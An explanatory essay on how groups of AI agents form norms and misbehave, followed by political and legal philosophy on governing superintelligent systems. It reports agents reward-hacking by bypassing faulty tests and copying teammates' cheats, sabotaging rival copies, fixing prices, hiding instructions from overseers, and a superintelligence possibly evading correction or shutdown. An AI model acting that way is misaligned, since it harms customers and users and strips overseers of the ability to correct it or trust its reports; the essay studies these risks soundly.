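Researchers can already put many AI agents together and watch whether they form conventions, punish cheats or settle disputes. Each agent is a program in which a large language model, trained mainly on human text, chooses what to do next. Usually all the agents in a group run the same model and differ only in their instructions and what they have seen. Researchers can therefore learn something from these experiments about copied minds as well as artificial ones.

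### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a naming game. Agents were paired at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its last five games, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, every agent in populations of 24 was using the same letter by about the 15th round. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

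Nobody proposed a common letter, so this is coordination without a central authority. It also involves no enforcement, because the rules of the game impose the 50-point loss on both players. A simple mathematical model of the game that does not represent language predicts much the same course of events.

The choice of letter was less predictable. When the list had only two letters, Q and M, agents with no memory chose them about equally often, so testing a single agent before its first game would have shown no bias. Yet populations usually settled on one letter in particular, because of how agents reacted after failing to match a partner with either letter. An agent running Llama 3.1 that played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had played the same two games in the opposite order chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third game this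 had tilted the whole population slightly towards M, and each success with M then made M more likely.

Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn a settled convention. In similar experiments with people, it took about 25 per cent of the group. With language models, it took from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. One model abandoned the less favoured letter without any planted agents. An operator trying to protect a convention among AI agents could not rely on the human figure.

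### Paying to reward and punish

Matching letters benefits every agent, so a harder test is whether agents will give something up for the group and use their own resources to make others do the same. In GovSim (2024), an early simulation of a shared resource, smaller models tended to use the resource up. Agents in GovSim could not spend their own resources on sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added that option in a different game.

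Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among its members. If all seven share a pool, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. Each agent therefore does best by giving nothing, but if everybody gives everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20.

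Before contributing, agents choose between a group whose members cannot reward or punish each other and a group whose members can, using 20 more tokens that each receives to keep or spend. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment takes three away. The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in 2006.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
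|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in late rounds | Near 0 in late rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The last three rows are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. As a group they contributed less and free-rode more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself bring cooperation. The results support that conclusion, but they are weaker evidence that reasoning causes free-riding, because all the reasoning models came from one company, two were run only once, and o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

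The cooperators may not have understood the game better than the free riders. In one round, Llama 3.3 justified giving all 20 tokens partly by claiming that this would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. But each token given returned only 0.23 tokens to the giver, so giving would lower its payoff unless others rewarded it. The o1-mini agents correctly worked out that they would earn more by free-riding, and most joined the group where nobody could punish them.

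Every model preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people preferred punishments. The models' preference makes some sense in this game, because a reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens. But rewards only work well on agents already inclined to cooperate, and a group that never punishes has little to use against agents that aren't. The researchers doubt whether the models understood deterrence at all.

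### What happens after one agent cheats

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of rule-breaking among agents, with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to bypass a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it.

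When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, but others from the company also cheated more after seeing accepted cheats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more readily than an OpenAI one, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

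Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected in the record. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the culprit. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both effects seem to be real. The first is that agents think cheating is permitted. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and weren't told this. Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason, and one wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". The second is that agents can learn how to cheat from the record. Even a rejected cheat is a working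 example, and an unlabelled snippet of cheating code, with no teammate's name on it, raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

The agents in these experiments had little to lose, so the results don't show that sanctions fail to work on AI agents. In most of the experiments, an agent submitted once and had no later round in which it could be penalized. Under automatic grading, honest code also failed the faulty test and got the label "rejected", so cheating carried no extra penalty. Stingless bees kill their surplus queens, but this fails as a deterrent for the same reason. A reviewer that reads the code can treat honest work differently from cheating, which may be why there was less copying in the experiment that used one.

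The study shows that publicising an offence can spread it, even when the verdict is published with it. Honeybees avoid this by eating worker-laid eggs. The software equivalent would be deleting a rejected cheat from the record, and Vaid suggests testing whether that stops the spread.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better, if they came in time. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two warnings. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheat spread, 30 per cent of agents were cheating if honest agents stayed silent and 12 per cent if they posted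 warnings.

The habit of cheating did not always last. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32 per cent of the comparison group. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. In the networks, nobody cheated on the second problem. Unlike a human offender, who keeps the habit, an agent may lose it when the conversation ends.

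### Turf wars, truces and price-fixing

The agents in Vaid's experiments were on the same side, whereas Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of one model that received incompatible orders. Each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Copies of every model tested soon began to sabotage their rivals. They locked one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly killed competing work, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Although the copies came from the same model, they did not act as a single agent, because their goals differed.

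Over 120 four-hour episodes per model, most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent shutting the others out or did not end at all. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, in which the agents explained their conflicting orders, removed the malicious code and asked for a human to decide. However, Mythos models sometimes locked out their rivals before making peace. When an agent can win by force but chooses to negotiate, the others depend on its goodwill, which is closer to domination than to a norm.

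In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents went further and made a rule that they would test the three versions against each other and keep the fastest. The losers accepted the result. Bees and bacteria cannot propose a procedure, consent to it and follow it against their own aims, as these agents did. One agent also looked, as a human politician might, for a measure that seemed neutral but would favour its own version. By conceding, though, the losers abandoned their users' orders, so an institution that prevents conflict among agents can still fail the people they work for.

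Price-fixing is a clearer example. Anthropic set up markets with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they didn't, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. On the functional reading, this is successful coordination, even though customers pay higher prices as a result.

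Copies with the same goal tend to do the same thing at the same moment, which is the opposite of the problem with copies that have different goals. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project an identical name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents settled on one strategy and defected together. Agents competing for time on a shared system checked it up to 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent's tactic was reasonable only if few others used it.

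Groups of agents are also worse than a swarm of bees at combining what they know. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options. The evidence they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts needed to choose correctly were scattered among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of people also make the error of choosing the option that their shared evidence favours. Unlike scout bees, these agents could not inspect the options for themselves.

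The company argues that human societies handle trust through reputations, courts and reviewers, and that agents enter a market with none of these. Reputation also keeps enforcers honest in the model by Mohlin and colleagues.

### Who polices the machines?

In *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), the criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli argues that criminologists should study AI agents as participants in society and not only as tools for committing or predicting crime. He separates three kinds of misconduct. Deviant behaviour departs from what designers or users expect, unlawful behaviour breaks a regulation or contract, and criminal behaviour falls under criminal law. He also distinguishes between systems built to commit crimes and harmless-looking agents whose interactions give rise to harmful behaviour.

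Real incidents seem to include both kinds. As an example of the first, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that divided an attack among several agents to get past their safeguards. He also describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. His first lesson is that safe individuals often do not make a safe group, and the experiments by Ashery and Vaid suggest the same.

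Campedelli asks whether theories of human crime will fit machines. According to differential association, one of the main theories, people learn crime from those around them when messages in favour of breaking the law outweigh messages against it. Vaid's agents behaved much as this predicts, with accepted cheats counting in favour of cheating and warnings counting against it. But the theory puts most weight on close personal ties, and the agents copied teammates they had never met. Campedelli also expects imitation among machines to be faster than among people and free of guilt.

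He uses "agency" in a functional sense, so a system counts as an agent if it interacts, acts on its own and adapts, whatever its mental states. That is enough to study patterns of misconduct, but not to decide who is guilty. AI systems are not legal persons, and when harm emerges from many agents at once, it may be impossible to trace it to a user or programmer, a problem lawyers call a liability gap.

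Campedelli also asks how policing would have to change. Human officers could not read every message between thousands of agents, so other AI systems are the obvious candidates for the job. Vaid's reviewer is a small but encouraging example. It ran the same model as the agents it checked, and although those agents cheated almost every time they saw a cheat that had been accepted, the reviewer caught nearly all the cheats. At least in this case, a model could police other copies of itself when it was given a different job from theirs.

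Catching cheats is only part of policing, however, because cheats still spread after they are rejected. Vaid also mentions a study in which agents reported a cheat to the group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Agents may also fool or recruit their overseers. Campedelli lists experiments in which agents hid instructions inside ordinary text, or produced work that looked compliant while pursuing a forbidden goal. Agents that can fix prices without a private channel would be hard to catch by reading their messages.

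### Have the models simply learned this from us?

Language models learn from human writing, so if they follow group norms, they may be reproducing ours. Partly for this reason, Vaid predicted that agents would respond to a group's approval as people do. Even o1-mini's free-riding is the standard answer that economics textbooks give for that kind of game. These results are useful for managing AI systems, but they are weak evidence about minds with no human origins.

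This objection weakens some findings more than others. Conventions also arise in the mathematical naming game, whose players aren't trained on human text. According to Campedelli's survey of cases, simple pricing algorithms that long predate language models learned to keep prices high in the German petrol market. When systems with and without training on human text behave the same way, the structure of the situation is the more likely cause. The finding that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission has no such support, because the effect depends on understanding the word.

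The models might also become less human over time. Developers are running short of fresh human text and increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Campedelli argues that without enough human data, this training will make the models' behaviour less and less like ours. Their behaviour would still derive from human culture, though in distorted form, so they would not be independent examples of what minds can be like.

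A quicker approach is to ask a model to play an alien. In *What if LLMs Have Different World Views*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2024) simulated civilisations that could cooperate, hide or attack, and had a language model make each one's decisions. They took many of the aliens from fiction, including Klingons, Vulcans and the Borg, and gave each civilisation a pacifist, militarist or isolationist outlook. A second program rejected any decision that did not fit the civilisation's outlook.

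The simulation's militarists were programmed to attack any weaker civilisation they found, so the results do not support Stephen Hawking's warning against revealing ourselves to aliens, although Jin and colleagues conclude that they do. More interestingly, when news took several rounds to arrive, militarists facing an equal or stronger civilisation prepared for war before attacking. With GPT-4, the delay changed 62 per cent of militarists' public decisions but only 21 per cent of pacifists'. Yet one militarist explained its plans by referring to "this dark forest universe", an image from Liu Cixin's sequel to *The Three-Body Problem*, so it was playing an alien from human fiction. The researchers acknowledge that language models have an Earth-centred bias.

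Instructions may not shift a model's values much either. The 2026 post *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* describes tests of whether models defer to the cosmic host, Bostrom's name for whatever entities' preferences prevail across the cosmos. In 30 scenarios, models chose between human welfare, reducing suffering and deferring to the host's norms, then chose again after reading a long set of principles that treated the host as 90 per cent likely to exist.

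Claude Opus 4.6 deferred to the host in 7 per cent of its answers before and 10 per cent after, a difference of about three answers in 90 with three runs of each scenario. Opus 4.5 did become 18 points less focused on human welfare, but nearly all of that change went to reducing suffering, which is also a familiar human concern. In a separate debate, an older Claude model instructed to favour the host conceded to its critic by about the 24th turn.

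Google's Gemini 3 Pro shifted more, from 18 to 35 per cent, so human-centred answers are not fixed in all language models. Its successor shifted by 12 points. The samples are small, and the test is partly circular because other language models wrote the scenarios from science fiction and myth. The test also changed only what the models read, not how they were trained. Retraining a model on the same principles might change its answers much more, but people would still have chosen the principles.

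## Can there be government, and not only control, across a large gap in ability?

The researchers who ran these experiments could rewrite their agents' instructions or switch them off, and the agents could do nothing similar in return. In his chapter *Of Justice* (1751), the philosopher David Hume denied that there could be justice between parties so unequal. He imagines a species of rational creatures that live among us but are too weak in body and mind to resist us or ever make us feel their resentment. Out of humanity, we would have to give them "gentle usage", but justice would place no limits on us. The creatures could own nothing, since they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it.

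Hume's reason is that justice exists only because it is useful. Nobody would need property if every good were as plentiful as air, or contracts if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will save them, because the usual rules no longer protect anyone. Restraint between equals benefits both sides, but the strong gain nothing by respecting the property of creatures that can't retaliate.

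Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over "Indians" had "tempted us to imagine" that they were in it too, and so to abandon justice and even humanity towards them. The danger in the argument is that the stronger party decides who is too weak to count, and can profit from deciding wrongly.

The argument also applies if humans are the weaker creatures. We could then hope at most for gentle treatment, and only if the stronger mind had something like the compassion that Hume assumed people have.

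### Five facts about human beings

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart makes a similar argument in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He assumes that people want to survive, and argues that, given five facts about them, any society that lasts must have rules that limit violence, protect some property and make promises binding. Hart calls these rules the "minimum content of natural law". He stresses that each fact could have been otherwise, so we can ask what would happen to the rules if one of them were different.

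People need laws against violence because they can kill one another. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart imagines people with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, who extract their food from the air. If everyone were like this, no one would need secure farmland or laws against violence. But if one crab lived among ordinary people, they would still need protection from it, while the crab would get no protection in return for its restraint. An AI with backups in many countries would be more like the lone crab.

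Humans are approximately equal in power, so no one can subdue the others for long without help. If some were vastly more powerful, the law-abiding majority could not punish them. Hart expected that the weak would then submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their "protection". Strong rivals might still accept some rules about matters they didn't want to fight over. Several superintelligences could likewise have something like law among themselves while everyone else had only their protection.

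**Limited altruism.** Angels would not need rules against harm, because they would never be tempted to harm anyone, but they would still need conventions, such as which side of the road to keep to. Devils who wanted to destroy others whatever happened to themselves could not live under rules at all. Kant's devils could, because they wanted to survive.

**Limited resources.** People need property because food and shelter are scarce, and they need contracts because they divide up work. A mind without needs would need neither property nor contracts. But if Minsky is right that every problem-solver has limited materials, this fact is likely to apply to more kinds of minds than the others do. A mind that could do every job itself would still have less reason to make promises.

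**Limited understanding and strength of will.** Most people can see that mutual restraint benefits them, but some give in to temptation. Hart thinks sanctions are necessary mainly to assure those who obey willingly that others won't exploit them. A mind with unlimited attention would never forget a rule or break one in a fit of temper. But it might still break one if it calculated that it would gain, and it would be better than we are at finding such opportunities.

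Approximate equality matters most here, because without it nobody can enforce the other rules against the strong. Even so, Hart accepts in the 1958 article that a slave-owning society can have law, as long as the law gives at least some group the basic protections. Those without protection would have no reason to obey except fear. A legal system can therefore govern one group while only controlling another.

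### Does government depend on similar minds?

Hume and Hart were mainly concerned with strength. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) makes a similar argument about understanding, claiming that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern.

Rost's test case is a superintelligent authority with a narrow job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all their other powers. They can override or dissolve the authority, and they must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the authority sincerely tries to do its job, so the problems he finds would remain even if engineers made it well-meaning. He judges it by six requirements and considers each one necessary.

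| Requirement | Human example | Problem with a superintelligence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | A secret formula used in criminal sentencing | Nobody can follow its reasoning | New theory |
| Accountability: it explains itself and faces consequences | Central banks | Overseers can't evaluate its explanations | Technical progress |
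| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | It may be able to evade any constraint | Technical progress |
| Non-domination: people can effectively contest its power | The European Commission | It could interfere at will, even if it never does | New theory |
| Subsidiarity: it does only what lower levels can't | Objections by national parliaments to EU laws | It is better at nearly everything, so its job keeps growing | Better design |
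| Resilience: the system can survive its failure | Financial regulation after 2008 | Too much depends on one agent | Better design |

Rost calls the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural because they would arise no matter how anyone built the authority. The other two failures depend at least partly on what engineers can do.

Corrigibility shows why the technical problems are hard. A Roman dictator held office for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned at once. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. A superintelligence might accept correction because it valued doing so, but someone would first have to give it the right values. Engineers might build constraints that it couldn't escape, but nobody has shown how. Rost also leaves open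 the possibility that it would decide for itself that keeping people's trust helped it govern well.

Rost thinks better design might solve other, more familiar problems. An authority's job can grow because impressed legislatures give it more to do, because it steps in during a crisis, or because its original task has no clear boundary. Existing safeguards against this are weak. In 2012, 12 national parliaments objected that a proposed EU law on collective action went beyond the EU's proper role. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because it lacked support among governments. Rost suggests boundaries that an independent body can enforce. For resilience, he suggests several AI systems that check one another, though agents that can secretly fix prices might also collude against their overseers.

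### Reasons that nobody can follow

The problem with legitimacy comes from the American philosopher John Rawls's view that political power is legitimate only if its holders can justify it with "public reason", meaning reasons that all reasonable citizens could understand and accept. Being right doesn't by itself make power legitimate. A doctor may know better than her patient what he should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control his diet.

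Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack access to the reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they couldn't follow it even with full access. COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime, was simple enough for people to understand, but it was opaque because its developer kept the method a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS but required warnings about its limits and barred judges from letting it determine the sentence. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because a superintelligence that could only think in ways humans can follow would lose its advantage.

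A good answer can be much harder to find than to check. A computer may have to search through billions of railway timetables to find the best one, but a clerk can confirm that no two trains in it need the same platform at the same time. Public reason could survive where people can check decisions in this way, but it would be hard to sustain where a decision depended on, say, a forecast of how a whole society would change over 50 years.

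Rost considers the objection that his result is circular, since he takes his requirements from democratic theory and applies them to something he has defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that human institutions vary in how well they meet the same requirements. This shows that the requirements can be used to distinguish between institutions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because an authority whose reasons nobody can follow fails the test of public reason by definition. It remains unclear how often governing better requires reasons that nobody can follow, and Rost accepts that engineers might solve the problem if it proved to be only opacity.

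*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as a matter of whether people recognise decisions as "reasoned, authored, and answerable". By this standard, even a correct decision looks arbitrary if nobody can explain it. But a superintelligence might be very good at inventing explanations that satisfy people and have little to do with how it decided. It would then appear legitimate while failing Rawls's test.

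Limiting the machine to advice may not keep people in charge of decisions for long. Suppose a judge is right in 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases and a program in 85 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the program is right 59 per cent of the time, so the judge has good reason to reconsider but not to defer automatically. If the program is right in 99 per cent of cases, it is right in 96 per cent of disagreements. A judge who cared only about accuracy would then almost always defer, and the program would in effect be deciding the cases.

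Domination is a separate problem. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are dominated, and so unfree, if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. When an institution dominates people, they can usually narrow its mandate or replace its officials. Rost argues that these remedies fail when the power comes from the gap in ability itself. But the problem may depend on engineering more than his classification suggests. If a machine could not evade its shutdown switch, people would have some control over it, though they might not know when to use the switch.

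### Why separate checks can fail together

Central banks seem to show that people can control experts they don't fully understand. Legislators give a bank independence because politicians are tempted to boost the economy before elections. They can still keep it in check because it publishes minutes, its leaders testify before the legislature, and politicians choose who runs it. If the minutes are obscure, legislators can question the governor, and if the answers are poor, they can appoint someone else next time.

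Rost argues that these checks are independent only because legislators and their staff can judge for themselves how well the bank is doing. If they couldn't, they wouldn't understand the minutes, be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, or know whom to replace. Legitimacy and non-domination would be weakened too, because citizens need to judge a decision before they can accept or contest it.

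For example, if each of three checks misses one abuse in ten, and the misses are independent, only one abuse in a thousand escapes all three. But if all three rely on the same experts, who miss one abuse in ten, then one in ten escapes. A fourth check that relied on those experts would make no difference.

The checks may still partly work. Voters can punish a government for high inflation without understanding economics, because they see the prices in shops. Rost himself considers sanctions the most tractable part of accountability, as long as the authority can't evade them. People may therefore be able to oversee a superintelligence whose results they can see, even if they can't follow its reasons.

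### Can a good record replace understanding?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority fits this possibility. He holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. A sailor who wants to avoid rocks has reason to follow a good pilot, even if the sailor can't read the chart. He only needs a way to tell that the pilot is good, such as a long record of safe voyages.

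Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for a superintelligence, but sees two difficulties. Judging a record means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and a powerful authority may change the world so much that nobody can compare the two. The authority could also anticipate how people will measure its success and influence those measurements. People might try to choose better measures, but the authority might be the only one able to say which measures capture what they care about.

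These difficulties vary with the task. Anyone can see whether an authority has kept a river below a mark on a bridge, but even a century of favourable statistics might prove little about whether it has made a country flourish. Rost suggests restricting such an authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes. A good record also can't rule out that the authority is waiting until people trust it with more power. Raz's theory therefore supports small, revocable grants of power much more strongly than a permanent one.

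### The reasonable person and the guilty mind

Lawyers face a more immediate version of these problems, because many legal rules refer to human characteristics. Kolt gives two examples in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026). In a negligence case, a court asks how much care a "reasonable person" would have taken. Most serious crimes require a "guilty mind", such as an intention to kill.

One solution is to adapt these concepts by setting a "reasonable robot" standard and defining intent for algorithms. The standard would have to rise with ability, because a machine that can watch every crossing in a city at once would be careless if it noticed only as much as an ordinary driver.

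The other solution is to design AI systems not to do anything that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. Recent AI laws in California and New York similarly refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This approach only partly avoids the question of whether a machine has a mind. Someone who takes the wrong umbrella by mistake is not a thief, so a court would still have to decide what the imaginary human had intended.

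Some harms have no human counterpart. Kolt gives the example of billions of agents making rapid decisions that are harmless individually but destructive in combination. Lawyers have faced similar problems with companies and governments, which can also do things that no individual can, and Kolt describes lawyers' record on these problems as mixed.

Kolt also doubts that sanctions alone would be enough. An AI told to make as much profit as it legally can might find loopholes that no human would notice. He sees more promise in what Hart called the "internal point of view", the attitude of people who use rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct. An AI with this attitude might respect the purpose of a law even when nobody was watching. But nobody knows how to reliably give an AI this attitude, or how to tell whether an AI has it or only behaves well during tests.

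If AI systems wrote the laws, they might also change rules faster than people could learn them, issue judgments that no human could follow, or demand precautions that no human could take. Rules that adapted to each situation in real time would be neither general nor public. Kolt, drawing partly on Fuller, argues that such rules would be an exercise of arbitrary power rather than law.

This suggests a less demanding standard than public reason. To live under law, people must be able to know the rules, obey them and challenge how officials apply them, but they don't need to understand why each rule is the best available. Drivers can obey a speed limit without seeing the accident statistics behind it. A superintelligence could meet much of this standard by making a few simple rules and rarely changing them.

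Government across such a gap would also have to leave room for disagreement. Human police miss most minor offences, whereas AI systems might catch them all. Kolt fears that perfect enforcement would make civil disobedience impossible, and that people trying to challenge a law might be punished before a court heard their case.

### Could an artificial agent be a party to justice?

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI could be a full member of a just society, even if it felt nothing. They rely on Rawls's account of a person, which requires two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life.

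Neither power obviously requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Citizens must understand principles of justice and apply them to particular cases, but Rawls says nothing about what this must feel like. Some philosophers hold that having a desire means being disposed to feel pleasure, while others think a disposition to act is enough. Rawls wanted an account of the person that people with different philosophies could share, so he could not build either theory of desire into it.

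Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also object to adding a separate test for sentience. They argue that no test would satisfy all reasonable people, and that even humans could not prove their sentience to that standard. If standing depended on how much someone could feel, a person with a reduced capacity for pleasure would count for less, which they find appalling.

They don't think any present AI system has the two powers, and they expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately. They also think people could recognise the powers from behaviour alone, but this is difficult because Rawls requires citizens to act from principles of justice, not merely in line with them. Kolt finds the same difficulty with the internal point of view.

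If such an agent existed, we could add sentience to Rawls's account, reject the account, give artificial persons the same rights as humans, or rethink what the two kinds of person owe each other. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour the last option. They believe artificial persons would have valid claims on society, but that we would need to rebuild Rawls's principles.

Rawls, like Hume, thought that justice arises among people who are roughly equal in power and face moderate scarcity. An artificial person might not meet these conditions, since it might be able to copy itself and live indefinitely, and might not need human cooperation. Counting votes also requires a way to count persons, which copying and merging would make difficult.

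Third, Rawls derives his principles by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. They would have to imagine every position they might occupy, and humans may be unable to imagine being an artificial person, especially one with no inner life. But an AI trained on a vast amount of human writing could probably reason about our position much better than we could about its.

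Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hope that deeper ideas of fairness, freedom and equality can yield new principles. They don't say what the principles would be, or whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or live under separate ones, as nations do.

Their argument does not refute Rost's, because their artificial persons need only be about as capable as an ordinary human. But it does challenge Hume, whose weak but rational creatures could have both moral powers. If those powers are what makes someone a person, we would owe the creatures justice however helpless they were. The two moral powers determine who can take part in a just society, while rough equality gives the strong a selfish reason to join one. A superintelligence could therefore owe us justice and still have no selfish reason to provide it.

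### When humans are the more capable side

Rost writes that the assumption of similar minds has gone unexamined because it has always held. It has mostly held among adult citizens, but humans have also long ruled over beings that can't understand their reasons. A dog taken to the vet can't understand why, object to the treatment or choose another owner.

Rawls thought that we owe animals compassion but not justice, because they lack the two moral powers. He saw children differently because they have the potential to develop those powers. Critics find what his theory says about people with severe intellectual disabilities inadequate. Some philosophers also argue that animals should have a political standing of their own.

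Human societies have mostly dealt with such gaps through guardianship. Rost discusses fiduciary theories of government, according to which rulers have authority because they are bound to act in the interests of the people they rule. Those people need not have chosen their rulers, but the arrangement must be revocable. A small child can't revoke a parent's authority, but a court can, and it can also punish an owner who starves a dog. The child and the dog have some protection because their guardians answer to other adults, who are about as capable as the guardians and can understand what they did.

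If a superintelligence were our guardian, the equivalent check would be other superintelligences able to understand and restrain it. But they might discipline one another without protecting anyone weaker, as in the model by Mohlin and colleagues. Animal welfare laws exist because enough humans care about animals, without any animal having to persuade them. Unlike animals, humans could choose their guardians' aims and write the first rules while humans were still more capable.

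## Could one law bind species that share no biology or history?

Animal welfare laws bind only humans, but in the 1950s the American lawyer Andrew Haley proposed a law that would protect all intelligent beings from one another, whatever their nature. Haley specialised in radio law and had run a rocket company during the Second World War. According to Doyle (2024), in *Andrew G. Haley*, he began giving talks on space law in 1955, two years before the first satellite. That November he told the American Rocket Society that existing international law was a poor model for space because it served the states that had made it. He preferred natural law, the idea that people can discover principles of justice by reason and that these rank above any government's laws. But those principles were about humans, and Haley thought we could extend them to other intelligent beings only if doing so left those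 beings free and treated them justly.

Haley introduced the word "metalaw" in September 1956, at the International Astronautical Congress in Rome. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979), a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, quotes his definition of it as "the law governing the rights of intelligent beings of different natures". He had in mind a precedent from the sixteenth century, when Spanish thinkers such as Francisco de Vitoria appealed to natural law to defend the peoples of the Americas against the conquistadors.

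*Making Outer Space Legal* (2025), a history of these talks, argues that the idea also suited American policy. The United States wanted to fly satellites over other countries, which would have been illegal if each country owned all the space above it. A law that had to be fair to extraterrestrials could hardly start from national ownership of the sky. This helps explain why the idea appeared when it did, but it doesn't make the rule a bad one.

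### From the Golden Rule to the Great Rule

Under the Golden Rule, we treat others as we would wish them to treat us. Haley warned that this might destroy beings different in kind from us. For example, a considerate human host would give a guest plenty of oxygen, but oxygen poisons many microbes on Earth and might poison the guest. Time magazine reported the alternative he proposed in his Rome talk: "We must treat them as they desire to be treated." This became known as the Great Rule of Metalaw.

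Haley's version of the Golden Rule differs less from the original than it seems to. Under the original, a vegetarian who hopes her hosts will ask about her diet already has a reason to ask her guests about theirs. Haley's version requires her to ask, and drops the assumption that guests are much like their host.

He added two conditions for landing on an inhabited planet. The explorers must know that the visit will harm neither side, and the inhabitants must have invited them. As *Making Outer Space Legal* recounts, he thought it would be "better to destroy mankind" than to break these conditions. He also listed ways visitors might do harm without meaning to, including radio waves, engine heat, germs, and human ideas and customs.

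### Harmful wishes and unknown wishes

The obvious difficulty with the Great Rule is that others may wish for something terrible. Freitas quotes an early critic, S. W. Greenwood, who asked what an astronaut should do if an alien wanted the astronaut's ship, equipment and crew. Taken literally, the rule requires the astronaut to hand them over.

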